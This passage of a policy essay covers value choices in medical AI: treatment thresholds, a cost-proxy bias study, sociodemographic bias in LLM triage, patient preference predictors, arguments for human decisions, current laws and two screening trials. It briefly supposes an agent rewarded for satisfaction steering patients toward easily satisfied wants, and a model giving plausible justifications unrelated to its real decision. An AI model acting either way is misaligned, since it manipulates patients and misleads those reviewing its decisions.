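The program may be equally accurate for both of them. But if the developer sets a single 10% threshold for everybody, the program will recommend treatment to the cellist against her values, and making it more accurate will not correct that.

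The same formula can include effects on other parties, which can change the recommendation even when the patient's condition and wishes stay the same. Tuberculosis spreads, so treating the cellist would also protect the people around her. If the program adds 100 points for them, *B* rises to 175, her threshold falls to 12.5% and the program recommends treatment. If it counts what the accountant's insurer pays for his drugs as a cost of 12 points, his threshold rises from 5% to 17% and he gets no treatment.

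The formula depends on accurate probabilities and requires people to put everything they care about on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow choices, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people willingly trade one value against another. The cellist may be willing to accept numb fingers in exchange for a cure, but the woman who refuses dialysis is not offering a trade. If the formula counted overriding her refusal as just another harm, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Her refusal belongs outside the formula, as a limit on what the system may do. Gabriel similarly describes rights as claims that resist being added up with everything else.

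### When cost stood in for need

Developers usually choose a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the thing they want, rather than ask patients to score benefits and harms. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known medical example of a proxy going wrong, in a commercial program that picks out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, American organisations apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

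The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the scheme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, 4.8 against 3.8 on average. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

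The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and distrust of doctors. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore understated how much care Black patients needed, even though the cost predictions were accurate.

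To measure the effect on access, they simulated a program without the gap, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a more practical test, they trained three new programs on the same data, each to predict something different. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic illness. The program trained to predict illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the program trained to predict total cost.

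Those results show a conflict of values as well as a technical error. Cost is a reasonable target for someone trying to save money, which was part of the scheme's purpose, but the wrong one for a patient who wants help with her illnesses. Family doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected only a small part of the difference.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers kept working with the company, unpaid, hoping to put the improvement into a future version. The 84% comes from a test on existing records, which cannot measure how many more Black patients went on to receive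 help. Later accounts sometimes make the work sound finished, as when Ueda and colleagues write that changing the objective "dramatically improved equity".

### Values that nobody chose

In the cost case, someone chose the target. Language models, by contrast, acquire values from their training text and from the people who rate their answers, so a hospital can end up applying values that nobody there or at the developer chose.

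Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested this by taking a description of an emergency patient and changing only a social label, such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. They then had nine language models decide how urgent each version of the case was, what further tests to do, where to treat the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

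The final study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases in 32 variations and collected over 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for high-income patients. The pattern appeared in all nine models.

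A different recommendation is not always wrong, since a doctor might reasonably hesitate to send a homeless patient out into the cold. But neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found. Extra care can also injure patients through unnecessary procedures or insult them through unnecessary psychiatric referrals.

Newer models have not reliably improved. The same group repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. It recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o recommended it in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. The bias also differs between developers' models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models,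 found that Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers to other hospitals for uninsured patients.

In a test from October 2026, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues wrote 60 short dilemmas about openly ethical choices, each with a proposed action, and put them to five models three times (*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, 2026). Llama-3-8B, a small model, endorsed the action in 16.7% of its answers, while the other four (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) did so in 39–44%. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer in all three runs for only 51 of the 60 cases.

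The four larger models therefore lean much the same way overall, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since. The researchers set no right answers, so the study measured the models' tendencies and not their correctness, and four models that agree may share a mistake. The typical dilemma was only 18 words long, which gave the models much less information than a doctor would have about a real patient. Even so, a hospital that changes its supplier may change the ethical advice its doctors receive without anyone deciding to.

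### When people disagree or change their minds

Stefano Ermon points out that people from different backgrounds disagree about values, and Roman Yampolskiy points out that shared values change. If there is no agreed set of human values, it could seem hopeless for a hospital to state which values its system must serve.

Gabriel replies that people who disagree about morality can still agree on a fair way to choose principles. They may support the same principle for different reasons, as religious and secular people do with human rights. Or they can ask, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, what rules they would choose if they did not know their place in society. People who did not know whether they would be rich or poor would hardly accept using past spending to decide who needs a nurse. Gabriel thinks they would probably want safe systems, and suggests more tentatively that they would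 want opportunities for human control.

Voting is a third way, but many theorems show that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy even a few mild conditions at once. A majority can also overlook harms to a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, which for dialysis software would mean patients with kidney disease.

Even a fair procedure produces one rule for everyone, so the woman who refuses dialysis would have to live by other people's votes. It may be better to use the procedure to set a permitted range. For example, a health authority could allow tuberculosis software to use any threshold from 5% to 25%, with 10% as the default, and let each patient and doctor choose within those limits, which would accommodate both the accountant and the cellist. A similar range could apply to the stance a language model takes on ethical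 questions. Mitsuyama and colleagues recommend reporting a model's version, tendencies and consistency, and a hospital could compare this information with the range it permits. A written clinical constitution can record such a range and later form part of an assurance argument.

Within the range, the system needs each patient's own values, and these can change. The woman may accept dialysis in the spring because her granddaughter is expecting a baby. That is an ordinary change of mind, and the agent should act on it at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry more about changes the system itself causes. If developers reward an agent for satisfying patients, it can earn the reward by steering them towards wants that are easy to satisfy, and there is no agreed line between legitimate and illegitimate influence. As simple precautions, the agent can record when and why a patient made a choice, and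 ask again in neutral words on set dates or when her condition changes. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, likewise defines value alignment as an ongoing process.

### Predicting what a patient would want

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia cannot tell doctors what she wants. Doctors then usually turn to relatives, who often guess wrongly and may find the decision agonising. Bioethicists have proposed software, commonly called a patient preference predictor, to estimate what the patient would have chosen. One version would rely on surveys of people who resemble her in traits such as age, sex and religion. A more personal version would learn from her own messages, medical records and past decisions.

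The survey version treats her as a typical member of her groups, which is uncomfortably close to the bias that Omar and colleagues found. The personal version has the weaknesses of revealed preferences. Her messages may include little about ventilators or feeding tubes, and what she wrote at 60, in good health, may not reflect what she thought at 78.

A further objection applies even to a perfectly accurate predictor. Patients have a right to make their own choices, and correctly guessing what a patient would choose does not give her that choice. Supporters can answer that doctors accept a guess from the woman's daughter, which isn't the woman's own choice either. But the woman may have picked her daughter to speak for her, and may care more about who decides than about how accurate the guess is.

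If the software estimates a 70% chance that she would refuse a ventilator, someone must still decide whether 70% is enough to withhold it. Doctors can withdraw a ventilator later but cannot reverse a death, so wrongly using one and wrongly withholding one are not equally serious mistakes. Her own view of which is worse may be unusual, and that view is part of what the software is meant to predict.

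For these reasons, a predictor is easier to defend as evidence for relatives and doctors than as a substitute for them. The case for it is stronger if the patient delegated the prediction to it while she was well, and specified which records the software may read and whether her daughter may overrule it.

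## Decisions that ethics or law keeps for people

The objection to a perfectly accurate preference predictor does not depend on how well the software performs, but most everyday reasons for keeping a doctor in charge do, and they stop applying as software improves. For example, when California legislated on insurance decisions in 2024, one supporter argued in a statement published by the State Senate that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's medical history. A system that has processed the whole record may already be able to use more of that history than a doctor who has ten minutes to read it.

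Three other arguments, based on responsibility, reasons and respect, would apply even if a machine made better decisions than any doctor.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Normally the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does, because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns may follow rules that neither of them wrote or could have predicted, and then it seems unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon unless somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought that the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine all failed this test.

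Applied to a hospital, the argument has four premises:

1. If a medical decision wrongly harms a patient, somebody should be morally responsible.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. Nobody controls or foresees the individual decisions of a system that learned its rules from data.
4. The system cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it or call it to account.

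It follows that when the machine decides, nobody is responsible for some of the harm, so a person should decide instead.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. Suppose a hospital buys software knowing that it misses five cancers in every 1,000 people screened. The hospital can foresee that the software will miss some patients' cancers, even if it can't tell which patients they will be. People already accept responsibility on that basis. A company that sells a drug with a rare fatal side effect is responsible for how well it tested the drug and warned patients, even though it couldn't know who would die. Most medical software also stops learning before its release, unlike the machines Matthias had in mind, so a hospital can test the version it will use.

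Defenders of the argument can reply that accepting a risk is different from making a decision about a patient. If a doctor misses a tumour, the patient's widow can ask him what he saw on the scan and why he dismissed it, whereas if software misses it, the consultant who signed the mandate can only explain why the hospital accepted that error rate. Everyone involved may also have acted reasonably, with the developer running its tests, the regulator examining them and the hospital training its staff. The hospital may then blame whoever was closest to the error, such as a junior doctor who was supposed to check 200 scans that day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

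The reply identifies a real loss, but it does not show that a person has to make each decision. Medicine already accepts that patients sometimes die because a careful doctor made an honest mistake, and that nobody is to blame. A hospital can settle in advance who answers for what, as the insulin mandate does by naming a consultant. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, proposes something similar for a whole legal system. Medical AI would have no legal personality. The law would sort systems into four levels by how much they decide and how far they affect the relationship between doctor and patient, and each level would determine what the doctor must tell the patient and who is liable.

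### Reasons, and somebody to argue with

Suppose an insurer's software refuses to pay for a patient's back operation. The second argument for a human decision is that she is entitled to dispute the refusal:

1. A patient has a right to challenge a decision that seriously affects her.
2. To challenge it, she needs the reasons for it and access to somebody who can change it.
3. A machine can provide neither.

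Doctors are often bad at giving reasons too. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments that work without anyone knowing how, and argued that requiring software to be explainable could mean giving up accuracy. An experienced nurse may recognise that a child is very sick without being able to say what she noticed. A language model, by contrast, will keep explaining a refusal for as long as the patient wants, at any hour.

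But the explanation has to give the actual reasons for the decision. A language model can write a plausible justification that played no part in the decision, and a patient who refutes it has achieved nothing. People also invent reasons afterwards, but an appeal panel can question a doctor, who may realise that she was wrong and has the authority to change her decision.

The patient with the bad back needs to know which guideline the software applied and which facts about her it used, in case one of them is wrong, and she needs a person who can overturn the result. She doesn't need to know how the software works internally. This is an argument for a right of appeal, and the software can still decide first. That right protects her unless the decision takes effect before she can appeal. Nobody can appeal against the withdrawal of a ventilator after the patient has died, so a person has to decide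 first in that case.

### Decisions that express respect

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an early chatbot in the 1960s that could imitate a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, even if they could do it.

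His view suggests a more general argument about decisions that show a patient how other people regard her, such as refusing her a transplant or confining her to a psychiatric ward. To make such a decision respectfully, someone has to understand what it will mean for her and be willing to have it on their conscience. On this view, a machine can do neither, so the patient loses that respect when a machine decides, even if the decision is correct.

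One objection is that human decisions often express very little. A doctor who signs 40 forms before lunch has not grasped what each one means to the patient. Some patients would also rather deal with a machine. A man who is ashamed of his drinking may find it easier to admit to software, and a woman whose doctors have repeatedly disbelieved her may feel she gets a fairer hearing from it.

A defender can accept all this and reply that respect means letting patients choose who decides. Patients could then insist on a human decision or waive it. The man with the drinking problem may waive it, but a man whom doctors are detaining against his will has not made that choice. The argument from respect is therefore strongest for decisions that patients have not agreed to, and fairly weak for a scan that a patient is happy for software to read.

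### The harm of withholding a better system

Reserving a decision for people can lead to deaths. If a system makes fewer harmful mistakes than the available clinicians, forbidding it to decide causes avoidable harm, which health services have a duty to prevent. Suppose doctors miss eight cancers in every 1,000 people screened and the software misses five. In a programme that screens 100,000 people a year, leaving the decision to doctors would mean 300 more missed cancers annually. Those 300 people will probably never learn that the policy harmed them, which makes them easy to overlook.

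The case is stronger still where there is no clinician. If a man has run out of blood pressure tablets and the nearest doctor is a day's travel away, a rule that only a human may prescribe leaves him without treatment. The three arguments for a human decision are also weak in his case, because he gets no reasons, no respectful attention and nobody who answers for the outcome. In ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said enthusiasm for AI prescribing might be a response to "huge care gaps". He thought the technology was not nearly good enough at the time, though models have improved a great deal since. Stephan Fihn of the University of Washington thought AI prescribing could be good if developers tested it properly and regulators controlled it closely.

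Supporters of human decisions reasonably reply that a system that beats doctors in a well-staffed city hospital may not work as well in a village, where patients have different diseases and nobody can repeat a doubtful test. They also point out that shortages of doctors are partly a result of policy. If a health ministry can count a chatbot as primary care, it has less reason to train nurses, and poor patients may be left with machines permanently while rich ones see doctors. This risk is a good reason to limit how long the permission lasts and to keep hiring staff, but not to deny patients the medicine they need now.

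The claim that a machine performs better also requires a standard for judging its performance. Reading a scan for cancer has such a standard, because a biopsy or the next few years will show whether the patient had the disease. But no later test can show whether it was right to end life support for a patient whose wishes nobody knew. The argument from avoidable harm is therefore strong for diagnosis and dosing, but much weaker for decisions that depend on what people value.

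### Which human chooses

The Asilomar principle on human control does not specify which humans should choose. In 2007, a pregnant woman in China and her fetus died because her husband refused to sign the consent form for surgery, so human control of the decision did not protect her. Zhang describes how China then changed its rules so that a hospital manager can approve emergency treatment when staff cannot obtain the views of the patient or her close relatives.

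Four main parties could decide how an AI system may be used in a patient's care. The patient has the strongest claim, since it is her body, but she may be too ill to choose and can rarely judge the software. Her clinician can judge whether the software suits her case, but works for a hospital that may want to save time. The hospital has the staff to test a system and can compare its results across thousands of patients, but it has a financial interest in the decision. The state can protect patients who have no bargaining power, but only by making one rule for everybody.

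A sensible arrangement would make it harder to hand a decision to an AI system than to take it back. The system would decide only if the state permitted it, the hospital adopted it, the clinician thought it suitable and the patient accepted it. Any of them could later withdraw. But a clinician who overrules a more accurate system may harm a patient who wanted to rely on it. It would therefore be reasonable to require clinicians to record their reasons for overruling a system, while letting patients refuse it for themselves without giving a reason.

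### Consent and the right to refuse

A hospital can wrong a patient by failing to explain a risk clearly, even if the treatment is appropriate. Zhang describes a Chinese patient whose left eyelid drooped after surgery in 1999 to remove a fatty lump. The treatment had been appropriate, but the hospital had not clearly warned the family about this complication. The court found that the patient had lost the opportunity to decide whether to have the operation, and that this loss was itself an injury.

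A hospital that doesn't mention its software might take away a similar opportunity. Chinese law requires doctors to always explain a patient's condition and treatment, but to obtain explicit consent only for surgery and for special examinations or treatments. Zhang favours a two-part Australian test for what doctors must disclose. Doctors should volunteer what would matter to an average patient, and should also respond to what matters to the particular patient. By that test, a doctor probably doesn't need to mention software that sharpens an image, but should mention a system that chooses the treatment. If a patient asks whether a machine was involved, the doctor should answer truthfully.

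Zhang foresees two ways informed consent could go wrong when doctors use AI. They may protect themselves by reciting every possible risk of AI, which frightens patients and turns consent into a formality. Or they may explain only their own opinion and not mention the system's part in it.

Patients seem wary of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so attitudes may have changed. For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues collected interviews or long questionnaires from 20 people in the UK in late 2024. They sought people at high risk of unequal treatment, and 17 of the 20 identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. As an example, they described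 DAISY, a prototype that questions emergency patients, takes their temperature and blood pressure, and suggests tests and referrals for a practitioner to approve, amend or reject.

The 20 participants were cautiously optimistic, but all of them had concerns, including a loss of human autonomy, lower standards of care, discrimination and a lack of explanation. They thought responsibility was shared but placed it mainly with regulators. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but if other patients agree, a signed consent form will not satisfy them, because they expect somebody to have checked the system before anyone asks them to accept it.

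Patients who refuse the use of AI also need an alternative. A hospital that promises care from a person instead should tell them how long it takes and, if it knows, how accurate that care is compared with the AI.

### What the law requires now

Few laws prohibit a machine from making a medical decision. Most laws on medical AI regulate who can overrule the machine or what a company must do before selling it.

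| Rule | Decision it keeps for a person | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None in medicine | Understand, override and stop the system |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | Reconsider the decision after hearing the patient's side |
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing insured care as medically unnecessary | Evaluate the clinical issues and answer for the refusal |
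| California AB 1979 | Clinical work that requires a professional licence | Exercise independent judgment |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapeutic decisions and conversations | Talk to clients, and approve any plan that AI drafts |
| US FDA guidance | None | Review the basis of a recommendation, if the software is to escape regulation |
| H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress | None | Not specified |
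| Australian device rules | None | Not specified for general-purpose models |

In Europe, Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include much of the AI in medical devices as well as software for emergency triage. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although awareness alone may not make them catch errors. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. These rules don't require a person to approve each decision, so an insulin pump could comply even if nobody approved its individual doses overnight. The article requires separate confirmation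 by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

No hospital has to meet these requirements yet. Technical standards were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy diagnostic software in early 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The Commission can limit particular requirements where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection.

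Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Such decisions can be based on health data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest grounded in law.

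In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling narrowed a loophole in Article 22, where the word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. A risk score that hospital staff nearly always follow may also count as an automated decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the Commission's proposal to stop framing Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft from the member states had dropped the change. Negotiations over the wider package continued, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) was still a compromise text on 21 May.

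California's insurance law has the clearest example of a decision reserved for people (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must give the patient its reasons in writing, the criteria it used and instructions for filing a grievance. It must also give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for the refusal.

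Those duties give the patient with the bad back almost everything that the argument from reasons requires. The law also sensibly requires a clinician only for refusals, so an insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request. But the clinician works for the insurer, and the law sets no minimum time for a review, only deadlines of five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Washington State has a similar measure, SB 5395, which bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

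California extended the idea to treatment on 30 September 2026. *AB 1979* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can exercise independent judgment when AI informs their care. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents this as letting doctors make the final call. The bill's sponsor, the California Nurses Association (Medical Board of California, 2026), is a union, so it has an interest in its members' jobs as well as in patients.

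The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It does not list the functions that require a licence, so software that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor may become an early test case. The ban applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices, while a company that sells a health chatbot directly to the public is covered by the law's confidentiality rules. The ban gives the least protection to people who have only a chatbot to ask, although licensing boards keep their other powers.

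Weizenbaum's position is now close to being law in Illinois. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law on 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy and bars them from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and may handle appointments, bills and notes. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must receive a written explanation of its purpose and consent to its use. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

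The Act lets clients consent to an AI note-taker but not to an AI therapist. This restriction protects people in distress from untested products, but it also removes an option for those who can't find or afford a therapist. They can still turn to peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, all of which the Act exempts.

The US FDA regulates medical devices but does not reserve medical decisions for people. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation. One condition, under the statutory wording in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they do not have to rely primarily on it. The law firm Frier Levitt explains that the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what inputs it needs, and how its developers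 built and validated the algorithm. Software that does not meet this condition is still legal, but the FDA's medical device rules apply to it.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance exempted only software that offered a list of options, much like the WHO's suggestion that systems rank several answers. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' complaints that developers had to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. The complaint was reasonable, since adding two bad options to a good one gives a doctor no more control. The FDA now says it will generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided it meets the other conditions. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that this applies only when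 a single option is clinically plausible.

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions more strictly, because a clinician may have no time to review the software's reasoning. But it has not defined how urgent a decision must be to get this stricter treatment, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The guidance covers only software for health professionals, not tools for patients.

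H.R. 238 would go much further by letting AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorises it and the FDA approves the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, after his similar 2023 bill died in committee. As ABC News reported, the bill does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Utah has already waived some of its own licensing rules for a pilot of AI prescribing.

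Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software according to its supplier's intended purpose. A product supplied to diagnose, monitor or treat disease is a medical device, even if it runs on a general-purpose language model. The general-purpose model itself is not a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. If a man with chest pain asks such a model whether to call an ambulance, the rules for medical devices therefore do not apply to its answer.

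## Choosing between the machine, a person and both

Few laws reserve medical decisions for people, so a hospital usually has to work out for itself whether a machine, a clinician or both should decide. Because a machine and a clinician tend to make different mistakes, somebody has to judge how bad each kind is, not just which of them is right more often.

### Counting the mistakes

A test can miss a disease that a patient has, or raise a false alarm about one that she doesn't have. Its sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its miss rate is the share it doesn't. Its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, and its false alarm rate is the share it wrongly calls sick. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the disease. These figures give the average harm per patient, or expected loss:

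expected loss = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A clinician has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, while a machine has 90% for both. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 are sick and 9,000 are healthy. The clinician misses 200 of the sick patients and raises 450 false alarms. The machine misses 100 and raises 900. Choosing the machine avoids 100 misses but adds 450 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

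If the disease is a treatable cancer and a false alarm means one more scan, most people would put the ratio far above 4.5. They might put it lower if the disease grows slowly and a false alarm leads to surgery. The treatment threshold depends on the same kind of judgment, and more testing of the machine can't supply it.

The answer also depends on where the hospital uses the machine. In general screening, perhaps only 1% of people have the disease. The same machine would avoid 10 misses per 10,000 people but raise 495 extra false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using it.

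The hospital could also use both, raising the alarm only when the clinician and the machine both flag a patient as sick, or whenever either one does. The table gives the results for 10,000 patients at 10% prevalence, assuming that the clinician's mistakes and the machine's are unrelated. It counts each false alarm as one unit of loss.

| Who raises the alarm | Misses | False alarms | Loss if a miss is 3 times as bad | Loss if a miss is 10 times as bad |
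|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 200 | 450 | 1,050 | 2,450 |
| Machine | 100 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Only both together | 280 | 45 | 885 | 2,845 |
| Either one | 20 | 1,305 | 1,365 | 1,505 |

At each ratio, one of the combinations beats both the clinician and the machine. But the assumption is optimistic, because a faint tumour is hard for both of them to see. The calculations also assume that the clinician decides before she sees the machine's answer. In practice she often sees it first, which makes combining the two much less reliable.

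### An eye test that works alone

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is the best-studied machine that makes a diagnosis without a clinician. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. The disease is easiest to treat early. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the system reports whether she has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to be authorised by the FDA.

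*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed the patients' eyes for the system. Expert photographers took wider images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to establish who had the disease. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%.

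The researchers had discussed their targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA beforehand. A higher target for sensitivity is sensible here, since a false alarm sends the patient to an eye doctor who will examine her before treating anything. The sensitivity estimate passed its target, but the margin of error extended down to 81.8%. Another 40 participants had no completed grading from the reading centre. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

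The system could not give a result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor, and ten of these people had the disease. A clinic should therefore refer such patients rather than assume they are free of the disease. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, on better images and against an easier standard, so a hospital should expect a system to perform somewhat worse outside it.

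This trial did not compare the machine with ophthalmologists. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33%, 34% and 73% of disease by the same grading scale. But the machine should be compared with the care patients would actually get, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. If half of them attend and the ophthalmologist detects 73% of the disease, ordinary care finds about 37% of cases. A system in the family doctor's office that tested everyone would find about 87%. These estimates are rough, since people who skip examinations may differ from those who attend, and some patients will not go to the specialist after the machine's test either.

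Most data from later use concern access. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system. Unusually, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician. In the randomised ACCESS trial, an autonomous test raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

Neither figure measures how often the system is right in those clinics. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which reports the ACCESS result, points out that removing the clinician lets a clinic handle more patients but also ends any continual feedback. If nobody looks at the photographs the system clears, a clinic may learn of a miss only when the patient's sight gets worse. Having a specialist re-read a random sample of cleared photographs would be a cheap remedy. When a rival system, EyeArt, was checked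 on 30,405 screening episodes in England's national programme, it detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

Mammography is the best-tested case of radiologists and software sharing the work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which images need a second reading.

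*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned women at four sites to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the image without them, but could see the risk score throughout.

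Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported on a trial that enrolled nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with no significant increase in false alarms. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

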